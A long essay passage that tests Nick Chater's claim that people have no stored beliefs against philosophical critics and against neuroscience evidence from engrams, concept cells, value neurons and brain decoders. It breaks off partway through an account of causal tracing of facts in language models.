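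Chater accepted this point, which most people would take as a refutation, and referred readers to a defence he had written with Oaksford, *The falsity of folk theories* (1996). He compared chairs to witches. Someone who told medieval villagers that there were no witches would be denying that "witch" was a workable category, not that the women they had drowned were real. Similarly, the objects around a dining table exist, but "chair" is not a workable category for them.

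Paul Churchland had argued that chairs are an exception because manufacturers make them to a specification, so the concept must fit them. Chater replied that nobody designed money or democracy, and that even a chair-maker can't decide what counts as a chair, as becomes clear when lawyers have to define one.

Even if sound, this argument does not support the claim that a scanner would find nothing. A camera can photograph the things people call chairs, whether or not "chair" is a good category. If beliefs are unreal only because "belief" is a poor category, an instrument might still detect the states people call beliefs. The 2018 conclusion therefore has to rest on the psychological evidence.

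Chater also used to think that science would not affect talk of beliefs. In *Two Projects for Understanding the Mind* (1997), Chater and Pickering argued that beliefs explain actions by justifying them, whereas computational theories explain by giving causes, and that the two kinds of explanation never apply to the same phenomena. For example, whether someone who has lost her house key rings next door may depend on what she remembers of the neighbours' holiday plans. Since almost any general knowledge could matter, a programmer would have to write all of it down, which Chater and Pickering considered hopeless.

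Language models have since acquired general knowledge without anyone programming it in, so a computational system can now do much of what the two men thought out of reach. The two men may still be right about explanation, because nobody can yet explain in detail how such a model uses what it has learned. Chater made a similar claim in his 2018 book, that the human gift for finding patterns and metaphors was far beyond artificial intelligence. Collins doubted this at the time, and it looks much less plausible now.

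### Unstable answers

Chater writes that measuring people's attitude to risk repeatedly won't help, because "there are no risk preferences to measure". If that were so, averaging many measurements would reveal nothing stable. But political attitudes look far more stable when measurements are averaged, and answers to questionnaires about risk show a general tendency that lasts for months.

Someone's answers can also vary even if she consults the same stored preference each time, because she might combine it with whatever else the question brings to mind. Similarly, a cook who always follows the same recipe will make a different soup when the shop has run out of leeks.

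Collins's main objection is that Chater made little effort to find hidden depths before announcing that there were none. Identical twins resemble each other in their attitudes to risk, their patience and their politics, even when they grow up apart, so something beneath their improvised explanations must be responsible. This is a good reply to the claim that the surface is all there is, but it doesn't show that the cause is a belief or a preference. Tall identical twins may both keep hitting their heads on low beams, though neither has a stored wish to do so. Chater could grant that people inherit lasting tendencies and still deny that those tendencies have contents that anyone could read.

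### Invented reasons

The comparison with Anna Karenina shows that people can invent reasons where there are none, but not that they always do. Chater calls everyday explanations a fabrication from start to finish. Yet he concludes from Anna's case only that the same inventiveness "could" lie behind them, and the fictional example supports no more than that.

When someone gives a false explanation of an action, there can still be a true one. The split-brain patient who made up a story about a chicken shed to explain why he picked a shovel had in fact picked it because of the snow. Some explanations can also be tested. If Chater takes the train whenever parking in London is expensive and drives whenever it is free, then the cost of parking affects what he does, even if he mentions it without much thought.

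Gareth Drake, a clinical psychologist, thinks Chater also questions Anna at an unfair moment. Chater imagines a journalist asking about her motives as she is about to die. Drake replies that she would be in no state to tell a story, but that if a health worker gently asked how she felt, she might well say it was all too much. That answer would be informative about her state of mind, even though it wouldn't be a theory of her motives.

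### Whether traces are beliefs under another name

Drake agrees with much of what Chater says, including that patients don't carry around hidden wishes in the form of words or pictures. He thinks they have lasting brain circuitry that reliably produces certain states of mind in certain situations. He gives the example of a patient who suddenly recalls a dream in which a dance partner pushes her into a corner. A therapist would do better to ask whether the patient finds the therapist intrusive than to treat the dream as a disguised childhood wish.

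In his reply, Chater welcomes this as an "improvisational" view of therapy. He says the patient and therapist create an interpretation, much as critics interpret a poem. Some interpretations are better than others, but none is the true one. Past interpretations matter because they guide what the person does next.

The comparison with poems fails here because a patient goes on to act and a poem doesn't. If her dream is about the therapist, she should relax when the therapist becomes less pushy, but if it is about her childhood, the therapist's change should make little difference. Two interpretations that predict different behaviour aren't equally good, and whatever makes one predict better must have been in the patient before anyone interpreted her.

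So Chater, like Drake, needs something that lasts. In *Out with folk psychology, in with what?*, Blackmore and Troscianko (2019) admire the first half of his book but find that "the depths creep right back in" during the second, where he compares people to corals that grow layer by layer, and thoughts to drops of water that deepen the channels they run along.

The cognitive scientist Jim Davies made the same point with an example in Nautilus's *Many of Our Beliefs Are Unconscious* (2018). Suppose someone listing foods takes two minutes to think of eggplant. Davies says that during those two minutes, her belief that eggplant is a food was a memory she had not yet retrieved. Chater would have to say that it was not a thought until she became conscious of it, but he would presumably agree that she had a trace that produced it.

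For a fact like this, the two descriptions hardly differ. The trace was there beforehand, it made her say "eggplant" and not "gravel", and it would have had the same effect the next day. That is most of what people mean by a standing belief. Chater's own comparison with judges supports this reading, because precedents often settle a case before it reaches court, and a lawyer can look them up and predict the ruling.

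Chater's argument is much more convincing about motives and self-descriptions than about plain facts. A woman asked whether she is generous might remember a loan to her brother, a tip she didn't leave and something her mother used to say. Each of these memories could be definite and lasting without being a belief about her generosity. If she has never considered the question, and a different reminder would have led her to the opposite answer, then a scanner that read every memory would not find her opinion, because she had not formed one before she was asked.

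### One thought at a time

Davies also doubts that thinking is always conscious. He describes Pat, who is planning dinner as she drives towards a red light. A car in the left lane is signalling to turn left, so she takes the right lane. Someone reasoning in words would have to work out that the car would wait for oncoming traffic and hold her up, and it is absurd to suppose that Pat did this consciously while planning dinner.

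Chater allows for automatic activities such as walking, on the grounds that they don't involve interpretation. Blackmore and Troscianko call this circular because walking doesn't count as interpretation if the walker isn't attending to it, and Chater used attention to identify interpretation. They also found that he sometimes treats attention and interpretation as the same thing and sometimes makes one a condition of the other.

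Blackmore tried to catch herself having two thoughts at once. On a moorland walk she counted her steps while wondering whether two thoughts were possible, and then noticed that "The Holly and the Ivy" had been running through her head, perhaps since she passed a holly tree some minutes earlier. The reviewers don't treat this as strong evidence, since asking how many thoughts one is having may merge them into one.

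Who is right matters little for the question of storage, because a mind that can retrieve only one thing at a time could still store a great many. The experiment with foods and countries depends on a store of some kind, since people could list countries they had not been thinking about a moment before.

### Believing by halves

In an experiment from Davies's laboratory, people said that a ball rolling through a spiral tube would keep spiralling after it came out. They were wrong, but when they went to catch the ball, they moved their hands to the right place, so it is hard to say what they believed about the ball.

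The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks there is often no yes-or-no answer in such cases. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) describes a man who sincerely says that men and women are intellectually equal and would defend the claim passionately. Yet he is surprised when a woman says something clever in a meeting, and he needs more evidence to conclude that a woman is clever than that a man is. On Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism, to believe something is to fit a profile of ways of acting, feeling and reasoning, much as an extravert fits a profile. The man fits the egalitarian profile in some respects but not others, which Schwitzgebel calls *in-between believing*.

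Forgetting is a plainer case. As a student, Schwitzgebel knew the surname of his roommate's best friend. Later he couldn't recall it but could have picked it out from a list, and later still he could do even that only unreliably. He sees no precise moment when he stopped believing this was the man's name.

Schwitzgebel's man could sincerely report his views on equality and be wrong about them, as Chater would expect. Schwitzgebel and Chater both think that nobody needs to look for a sentence about equality inside the man's head, and Paul Churchland would agree. But the three draw different conclusions about whether beliefs exist.

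| | Do people have beliefs? | What lasts inside them | What an instrument could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chater (2018) | No, they make them up as they go | Traces of earlier thoughts | The traces and the present thought, but no motives |
| Schwitzgebel | Yes, to the degree that they fit the profile | Whatever produces the profile | Causes and signs of a belief |
| Churchland | Probably not | Brain states that sentences describe badly | The states that a better theory will put in place of beliefs |

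Chater and Schwitzgebel disagree mainly about what a belief would have to be. Chater assumes that everyday talk about beliefs refers to inner causes, and is therefore false if there are no such causes. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, argues that there are no objective grounds for thinking that ordinary people understand beliefs this way, and that recent experiments fit Gilbert Ryle's view well. If Curry is right, Chater has refuted a theory held by some psychologists and philosophers, but has not shown that ordinary people lack beliefs.

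Schwitzgebel's account can also accommodate the evidence Chater cites. A Swedish voter who defends the opposite of what he wrote ten minutes earlier doesn't closely fit the profile for believing in either policy, so he only half believes in each. But he almost perfectly fits the profile for believing that Stockholm is in Sweden. The experiments suggest that in-between believing is more common than people suppose, a conclusion that is more moderate than Chater's and better supported.

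### The case for storage

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend the view that Chater and Schwitzgebel both reject. They hold that people store beliefs as structured representations, as literally as a computer stores data. They also think that each person has several separate stores, which can contradict one another. For example, the philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that the nearby railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel.

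On this account, Schwitzgebel's egalitarian may store two contradictory beliefs, using one when he speaks and the other when he reacts. The account also explains fading memories differently, since a representation can remain stored while fewer and fewer cues retrieve it.

Schwitzgebel had asked, as a challenge, whether someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than 127. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that an experiment could answer this. Other things being equal, inferring something takes longer than retrieving it, so people should be slower to accept a claim they have to infer than one they have stored. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum admit that other things aren't always equal, since it may take longer to remember an old password than to infer that the universe contains more atoms than there have been presidents called Bush.

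Several of their arguments concern structure. People are quicker and make fewer mistakes when asked to pick out the spades and clubs from a pack of cards than when asked to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. The cards are the same, so the difference must come from how people represent the task. In another experiment, people read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". A 3 flashed too briefly to notice then made them quicker to respond to an 8, but an 8 did not make them quicker to respond to a 3. A simple association between the two numbers should have sped up responses in both directions.

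Other evidence concerns how beliefs change. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people turn knobs for no purpose and then asked them to tell the next participant that it was fun. They paid some people $1 and others $20. Those who got $1 later reported liking the task more than those who got $20. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that a dollar is a poor excuse for lying, so the lie conflicted with these people's belief that they were good, and they resolved the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun.

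Chater could argue that this result supports his view. Someone who praises a dull task for a dollar looks, even to herself, as if she enjoyed it. She would then be interpreting her own behaviour in the moment, as he says people do, without consulting any stored belief about whether she is a good person.

A related finding is harder for him to explain. When people rank a set of items and then choose between two that they ranked about equally, they tend to rank the chosen one higher afterwards. People with amnesia who can't form new conscious memories do this too, so they can't be relying on remembering what they chose. Their attitude to the item seems to have changed in some lasting way. It is unclear how general the effect is, since Alós-Ferrer and Granic found no sign of it with lotteries.

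The evidence for structure and the evidence for storage come from different experiments. The card sorters had just heard their instructions, and the people who saw the flashing numbers had just read the rule, so both results concern representations in current use. The amnesiacs kept something for longer, but a simple increase in liking would explain their behaviour, and a liking need not have parts as a sentence does. The *sleeper effect* comes closest to combining the two. People who reject a claim because it comes from a bad source can find it more convincing later, apparently because they remember the claim but forget its connection with the source. This suggests that they stored the claim as something separable from its source.

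Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum concede that their theory makes "a hash of our intuitions" about who believes what. Mandelbaum holds, for instance, that anyone who hears that dogs are made of paper believes it for a while, even if they dismiss it at once, because the representation is stored and starts to affect their thinking. Schwitzgebel replies that "representation is not belief". By Mandelbaum's standards, an instrument that found this representation would have found a belief, but the result would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know what the person thought about dogs.

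### Information without a profile

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, side with Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum and argue that the category of in-between believing lumps together quite different things. A man who can no longer recall his friend Konstantin's name has trouble retrieving what he has stored. Antonio feels sure of a higher power in church but can't defend the idea in a debate, which suggests that he has two conflicting beliefs. Ben reads an email saying that a bridge has closed and tells his wife, but the next morning he drives towards it, half asleep and out of habit. Schwitzgebel would say that each man fits a profile imperfectly. That is true, but it leaves out that a hint would help the first man, an argument might change Antonio's mind, and coffee might have kept Ben from making the mistake.

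Their second objection is that most beliefs have no profile to fit because no behaviour follows from one belief alone, as Chisholm had pointed out. Socrates believed that his cup contained hemlock, and he drank it. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena leads most people to do nothing. A belief that the rocks underfoot contain lithium may have no effect for years, then become important when industry needs batteries. Moore and Botterill conclude that beliefs are stored information, not dispositions of any kind.

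Schwitzgebel can reply that his profiles include reasoning and feeling as well as action. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena will infer that he died on an island and be surprised to read that he died in Paris. But what she infers also depends on what else she believes, so the profile has no clear limits.

The two sides nearly agree on one point. Moore and Botterill say that having a representation doesn't settle what a person "really believes", and that there may be no definite answer. They can therefore agree with Schwitzgebel that an instrument could identify everything the egalitarian has stored about men and women without settling whether he believes they are equal.

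They also warn against looking only for sentences. People know what lavender smells like, how a friend's face looks and how a foreign accent differs from their own, and they can draw conclusions from this knowledge even though they can't put much of it into words. A London taxi driver's knowledge of the streets is probably more like a map. An instrument that produced only sentences could give a correct description of a friend's face that also fitted many strangers, whom the person would never mistake for her friend.

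## 2005 to 2026: what has been read from brains

Chater's claim that a scanner would find no hidden beliefs or motives is partly a prediction about experiments, and neuroscientists have now run many relevant ones. They have switched on memories in mice, found human neurons that respond to one actress, tracked how much a monkey values a juice, and turned silent speech into text. How much we can learn about stored beliefs from each result depends on what the person or animal was doing during the measurements.

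### Memories that light can switch on

Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an *engram*. *Neuronal Ensembles Organize Activity to Generate Contextual Memory* defines it as a lasting physical or chemical change in a network of neurons. Activity in some of those neurons during an experience causes the change. Encountering part of the experience again reactivates those neurons and leads to recall.

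Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, looked for engrams in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where only 2–4% of cells become active in any one place. They altered mice so that strongly active neurons would make a protein that causes them to fire under blue light. A drug in the food blocked this labelling. The researchers withdrew the drug, gave the mice foot shocks in one box, and then restored the drug. When they later put the mice in a harmless box and shone light on the labelled cells, the mice froze, as frightened mice do.

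The mice froze about 15% of the time under the light, whereas mice typically freeze about 60% of the time in a box where they have been shocked. Freezing rose to about 25% when the researchers labelled cells for one day instead of two, which picked up fewer unrelated cells. It reached about 35% in mice that received light on both sides of the brain.

The controls make the result convincing. Light didn't cause freezing in mice that had never had a shock, or in mice whose labelled cells lacked the light-sensitive protein. Another group was shocked in one box, but the researchers had labelled the cells active in a different, harmless place. Those mice had a fear memory and working labels, and light still didn't make them freeze, so the effect depended on which cells fired. *Dietary polyphenols enhance optogenetic recall of fear memory in hippocampal dentate gyrus* repeated the basic finding.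 Liu and colleagues showed only that these cells were enough to produce the fear, but *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a review, cites later work in which silencing such cells during recall weakened it.

In 2013 Ramirez and others used the method to create a false memory, in a paper that Science in the Classroom's *Implanting false memories* reprints with notes. They labelled the cells that were active while mice explored box A, where nothing happened. The next day they shocked the mice in box B while using light to reactivate the box A cells. Afterwards the mice froze in box A, where they had never been shocked, but not in a third box, C. Mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein, or had it but received no light, did not freeze in box A. When the researchers labelled the cells for box C instead, the mice came to fear box C.

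These groups were small, with 6 to 12 mice each in the main comparisons, but in another experiment the mice also showed fear by avoiding a chamber. Researchers had used light to reactivate the brain cells that were active in that chamber while shocking the mice elsewhere. A dispositionalist can therefore say that the mice acquired part of a dispositional profile, and a representationalist can say that they acquired an inner state that explains it.

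The mice with the false memory also froze less than the controls in box B, where they had actually been shocked, perhaps because the two memories competed when they formed. Dennett's imagined surgeon, who wires a belief about a brother in Cleveland into a man's brain, would face a worse version of this problem, because a man has far more beliefs that a new one could disturb.

The researchers switched on a memory without reading it. They knew the labelled cells stood for box A because they had put the mouse in box A while the labelling was on. Someone given the same mouse without being told its history could activate the cells and watch the mouse freeze, but couldn't work out from the cells what the box looked like.

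### Whether a trace stays put

Some memory traces last after the animal can no longer use them. In *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus*, mice were briefly trained on the locations of some objects, and a day later they didn't retrieve the memory on their own. When the researchers used light to activate the connections from the cells that had been active in training, the mice explored the object that had moved more than the one that hadn't, as mice do when they remember the old arrangement.

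*Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* examines memories that mice form in infancy and normally forget. The researchers labelled the brain cells for the memory of a box when the mice were 17 days old. At 63 days, they activated those cells with light while giving the mice shocks in a different place, and the mice later froze in the original box. Being in that box also reactivated the labelled cells more than it did in control mice.

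These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a memory exists only while someone is recalling it. They also show that failing to remember something is poor evidence that no trace of it remains.

But the memory trace is spread across the brain and can change. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* reported engram cells for one memory in many parts of the brain. The researchers stimulated each part at several frequencies. Earlier work had shown that cells in the dentate gyrus respond well to 20 pulses of light a second, while cells in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, respond better to four. This may explain why the 2013 team could not create a false memory through CA1, where they used the same settings as in the dentate gyrus. The 2013 team instead suspected that CA1 distinguishes places partly by the timing of its activity, because the cells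 for two boxes overlapped by 30% in CA1, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus.

The review of dentate gyrus engrams also describes how memories there change as they get older. New neurons keep growing in the adult dentate gyrus and rewire its circuits, which makes the engram less specific, and mice begin to fear boxes that resemble the one where they received shocks. Preventing the growth of new neurons keeps the memory precise. A reader who learned to interpret a mouse's engram in the first week might therefore find the same cells a month later and wrongly conclude that the mouse still remembered that exact box.

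### Neurons for Jennifer Aniston and the Sydney Opera House

Surgeons sometimes put electrodes into the brains of patients with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) showed eight such patients pictures of people, animals and buildings while recording from 993 *units*, each a single neuron or a few close together. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and a typical responsive unit responded to only about 3% of the pictures it was tested with.

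One unit fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and hardly at all for anyone else. A unit in another patient fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in her Catwoman mask, and her written name. Altogether, 51 units responded to one person or thing across very different pictures, and eight of them also responded to a name. In later recordings, quoted in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, a neuron fired for Oprah Winfrey's face, her written name and her spoken name. Since a face has nothing in common with the sound of a name, these *concept cells* must be responding to who the person is.

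More than one neuron probably responds to each acquaintance. The electrodes reached only a tiny fraction of the patients' neurons, so if a single neuron stood for Jennifer Aniston, the researchers would almost certainly have missed it. The patients also saw only about 90 pictures in a session, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues inferred that each of these cells probably responds to several things, most of which they never showed. Rey, Gori and colleagues, in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, add that such cells tend to carry no sensory detail, so a full memory also needs the neocortex, the outer layers of the brain.

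One recording bears directly on belief. A patient looked at photographs of the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, and mistook the temple for the Opera House. A unit in the patient's hippocampus responded to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera", but not to "Eiffel Tower". The unit seems to have responded according to which building the patient thought it was, rather than which building was shown. But the buildings may look alike enough for the resemblance to have caused both the mistake and the unit's response to the temple. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to correct the patient and see whether the unit stopped responding to the temple.

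Even a perfect record of such cells would leave out most of what a belief report contains. When the Halle Berry cell fires, the patient may be thinking that Berry was good as Catwoman, wondering whether she ever played Catwoman, or hoping that she will play her again. The firing shows whom the thought is about, but not the rest of the proposition or the patient's attitude toward it.

*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* recorded concept neurons overnight, after patients had learned a picture story. It identified 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 of which also responded to its written name. Cells that responded to things in the story became active again during sleep, though not in the story's order. The recordings captured part of a memory that the person wasn't consciously recalling. But the researchers already knew the story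 and which picture each cell responded to, and the cells' activity showed what appeared in the story but not what happened in it.

### What a monkey would pay for grape juice

The closest thing to reading a desire comes from experiments on monkeys. In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between juices in varying amounts. If a monkey picks one drop of grape juice over two drops of apple, picks four drops of apple over one of grape, and is undecided at three, then a drop of grape is worth three of apple to that monkey. Padoa-Schioppa's later laboratory, at Washington University in St. Louis, describes three groups of neurons. Some track the value of one juice on offer, some track the value of whatever the monkey chooses, and some track which juice it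 chooses. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) report that many studies have confirmed that these neurons encode value.

The neurons' responses were also consistent in a way that many human preferences are not. In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (2007), Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found that a neuron's response to one option did not depend on the alternative. Harvard (2007) illustrated this with a restaurant menu, where the response to steak is the same whether the other dish is salmon or lobster. If every option gets one number whatever the alternative, choices can't be circular, because no set of numbers has A above B, B above C and C above A. The students who chose one gamble but set a higher price on the other did not behave as if they had one number for each. But they were doing two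 different tasks with unfamiliar gambles, whereas the monkeys were doing a single task with drinks they knew well.

The value signal nevertheless looks like something the brain works out on the spot. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes how the neurons adjust to the range of values currently available. Roughly,

$$\text{firing rate} = \text{baseline} + g \times \frac{V}{R},$$

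where *V* is the value of the offer, *R* is the range of values the monkey is currently seeing, and *g* is a constant. Say that *g* is 20 spikes a second and the baseline is zero. An offer worth 4 produces 20 spikes a second when offers run from 0 to 4, but only 10 when they run from 0 to 8. Someone who had fitted a decoder in the first situation would see 10 spikes in the second and conclude that the offer was worth 2.

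The study found that changing the ranges did not change the monkey's preferences, so some later stage in the brain must correct for the neurons' adjustment to the range. Without that correction, doubling the range of grape juice alone would halve the signal for grape, and the monkey would start demanding twice as much of it. The firing rate by itself is therefore not the monkey's valuation.

Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) showed monkeys two options one after the other (*Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*). Many neurons encoded the difference in value between the two once the second option appeared. The brain can't have stored that difference in advance, because the monkeys had seen only one option until then.

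Choices depend on the region that carries these signals, at least in mice. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues found matching groups of cells in a similar area (*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, 2020). When they switched the area off with light, the relative values of the juices changed erratically and choices became more variable.

The value a monkey places on a juice seems to be computed from something stored. A monkey that wants grape juice three times as much as apple today, and shows consistent preferences across different sets of juices, must have kept something from its earlier drinks. That could be a memory of the taste plus a general taste for sugar, which together yield a value when the monkey sees the cup and is thirsty. A fixed value would be less useful, since a drop of juice ought to be worth less after a long drink. Because researchers infer the values from the monkey's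 choices, their decoders are calibrated to its behavior, and nobody has used one to show that a monkey prefers a juice it keeps refusing.

### Intentions held for a few seconds

In *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain* (2007), Haynes, Sakai and colleagues asked eight people in a scanner to decide privately whether to add or subtract two numbers. After a delay of 2.7 to 10.8 seconds, the numbers appeared, followed by a screen with four possible answers. The answer each person picked showed which operation they had chosen. The answers appeared in random positions, so nobody could prepare a particular finger movement during the delay. A decoder identified the intention from activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

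That is well short of reading a mind. If the two intentions are equally common and the decoder errs equally often on both, each reading supplies

$$1 + 0.71 \log_2 0.71 + 0.29 \log_2 0.29 \approx 0.13 \text{ bits}$$

of the one bit needed to know the answer for certain. The 71% also comes from the best spot among many that the researchers searched, which probably flatters the method. But the control for finger movements was a good one, and overall activity was the same for both intentions, so the decoder wasn't just detecting that one task was harder.

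Once the person began the sum, the decoder failed in that region but succeeded in one further back. In the first region, it had detected a plan that the person had not yet started to carry out.

Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, revisited an earlier finding that scans can predict a free decision several seconds before the person is aware of making it. A prediction that is only better than chance could reflect a leaning that the person might still overcome, rather than a decision the brain had already made. But even a leaning is one of the causes of the choice, and the person couldn't have reported having it.

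*The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions* may offer more support for Chater's side. Its decoders could identify an intention when the person had a different reason for it, but not when the person was in a different context. If an intention were a single stored item that people kept from one context to the next, one might expect it to produce the same pattern of brain activity in both. But the researchers rated their evidence against a shared pattern as "anecdotal to moderate", and a scanner that averages over many thousands of neurons could easily miss one.

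### Words that someone hears or says silently

Jerry Tang and colleagues published the best-known language decoder in 2023. It used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood flow. Three people each listened to about 16 hours of stories in the scanner. The researchers used these recordings to build a model for each person that predicts how their brain will respond to a given text. To decode a new scan, the decoder uses a language model to propose possible next words, predicts the brain response to each with the person's model, and keeps the candidates whose predictions best fit the scan. The output usually caught some of the gist but few of the exact words.

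A decoder trained on one person did not work on another. According to Doctrow's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, people could also defeat it on purpose. If they named and imagined animals while a story played, or told themselves a different story, the program couldn't reproduce the story they were hearing. This helps protect privacy. It also suggests that the program tracked what people were attending to, and that what they merely knew made no visible difference.

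Because a language model supplies the wording, fluent output proves little about what was read from the brain. A fair test must compare it with what the program writes without useful brain data. *Brain-CLIPLM* made such comparisons using EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp. It found information about particular sentences beyond what the language model could guess, but argues that the realistic target for EEG is compressed meaning, in the form of a few keywords, rather than whole sentences.

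Decoding improves with more data. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) used 13.5 hours of scans from each of eight people. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) used recordings from 723 people who read or heard five million words in three languages. Their program could identify words that were absent from its training, and did better when people read than when they listened. In both projects, the researchers were decoding words they had just presented to the participants.

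Researchers have also decoded inner speech, which is more private. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement, in people with paralysis. Trying to speak, speaking silently and hearing speech produced related patterns there. At its best, a decoding system identified silently spoken sentences with 74% accuracy from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, where random guesses would almost never be right.

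When someone speaks silently so that a computer will say the words aloud, she is sending a message, which Rathkopf and colleagues would not count as mind reading. But *A brain-computer interface that reads inner thoughts* (Bownds, 2025) reports that the implant could also pick up some private inner speech while people did tasks such as counting, when they weren't trying to tell anyone the numbers. The researchers therefore tested ways to prevent the decoding of private speech. In one, decoding starts only after the user silently says a phrase such as "Chitty Chitty Bang Bang". MDLinx's *Breakthrough tech translates thoughts to speech* reports that the decoder recognised the phrase 98.75% of the time for one participant.

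The implant produces sentences, which can be true or false, so it comes closer to reading a proposition than any other instrument described so far. But the words alone don't show whether the person believes the sentence or wants it to be true.

### Has anyone read a standing belief?

Nobody appears to have read a belief from a human brain while the person was not thinking about it. Mouse engrams are lasting traces, but the experimenters supplied their content. The recordings from sleeping patients are the closest human case, but the recorded cells were firing at the time, and the researchers already knew what that firing represented. In the other studies covered here, researchers read responses to pictures, choices in progress, or words that someone was hearing or rehearsing.

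The instruments are part of the reason. Electrodes record neurons firing, EEG picks up the neurons' electrical fields, and fMRI tracks the blood flow that supports them. All three measure brain activity, which corresponds to the activations in an artificial neural network. If a belief persists through dreamless sleep, it presumably does so mainly in the connections between neurons, which correspond to the network's weights. No instrument can measure all of these connections individually in a living human brain.

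Researchers usually use a cue to detect a memory. They might show a suspect a photograph of a flat he denies having visited and look for a sign of recognition. That could be informative, but the cue works by bringing the memory to mind, much like asking a question and reading the answer before the person speaks. Chater could accept a successful result without changing his view, since he thinks people produce answers when asked.

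A better experiment would assign the belief at random. Suppose researchers teach 40 volunteers the geography of an imaginary country. Half learn that the town of Varn is north of the river, and half learn that it is south. A week later, with nobody mentioning Varn, a decoder tries to sort the volunteers into the two groups. If it sorts 26 or more correctly, the result is unlikely to be luck, because random guessing would do that well only about one time in 25.

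Several further conditions would have to hold. The volunteers must not be thinking about Varn, which is easiest to ensure if they are deeply asleep. A third group should learn the same sentences as part of a story they know to be false. If the decoder gives the same result for this group as for the believers, it has detected information about Varn but not whether the person believes it. The decoder should also have been trained on other facts, since otherwise it might be picking up an accidental difference in how the two groups were taught. Finally, the volunteers should use the state it reads, for example to work out whether a trip from Varn to a market on the south bank involves a bridge. To show that they do, someone would have to alter the state and see the answer about the bridge change while answers about other towns stayed the same.

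The hardest part is finding the opinion about Varn. A sleeping volunteer has a vast number of other opinions, and without a cue, nothing in the recording shows which one is about Varn. A neutral pulse to the brain might produce a response that depends on the brain's connections, but that response would also depend on all the other opinions.

A cruder version may be possible in mice. Researchers could let each mouse explore two boxes, label the cells for each box in a different colour, and then shock it in one of them, chosen at random. A colleague who didn't know which box was chosen would examine the dead mouse's brain and try to tell which box it had feared from the connections between the labelled cells and the cells that respond to shocks. If that worked, the colleague would have read a standing state from a brain with no activity, though they would still rely heavily on the coloured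 labels to know which cells corresponded to which box.

### What this gives Chater and his critics

Chater said that no instrument could read hidden motives, and so far none has. The signals that look most like desires arise when an offer appears, and the decoded intentions lasted seconds. Engrams also lose precision as the brain rewires itself, which fits his picture of a mind that keeps reworking its precedents. But none of this shows that stored motives don't exist. Instruments that can record only activity would miss any stored motive that wasn't active, so both sides should expect the failure to detect them.

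The engram experiments favour Chater's critics more clearly. Particular cells kept the trace of a particular box for weeks, and kept it even after the animal could no longer recall the box. When researchers interfered with those cells, the animal's behaviour changed towards that box and not another. The mouse that froze in box A was acting on a trace stored the day before. Chater allows for memory traces, but traces this specific do much of what people expect beliefs to do.

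Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that stored beliefs have structure, which the false-memory experiment does not establish. In that experiment, cells that had represented a neutral box became part of a fear of it. This could be a symbol entering a new sentence, but a simple association between the box and the shock would explain the result just as well. To find structure, experimenters would have to show that an animal distinguishes two memories made of the same parts in different arrangements, such as a light that predicts a tone and a tone that predicts a light. They would also have to show that they can change one memory without changing the other.

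## 2021 to 2026: finding, testing and changing facts inside language models

Researchers can record every activation in a language model, copy any of them from one run into another, change any weight, and then see what the model answers. Nobody can do this to a living brain. Since 2021, researchers have used this access to look for single facts, such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle."

### Tracing a fact through the layers

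A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each token has a list of activations, its *hidden state*, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, *attention* adds information from earlier tokens to the hidden state, and a *feed-forward* block adds the result of processing the token by itself. The model makes its prediction from the last token's hidden state after the final layer.

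Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that feed-forward blocks work as memories, which return a particular value when a matching key comes in. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the blocks that matter to particular facts. Their method, *causal tracing*, runs a model repeatedly on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

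1. In the clean run, the researchers record all the hidden states while the model predicts "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one hidden state from the clean run, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

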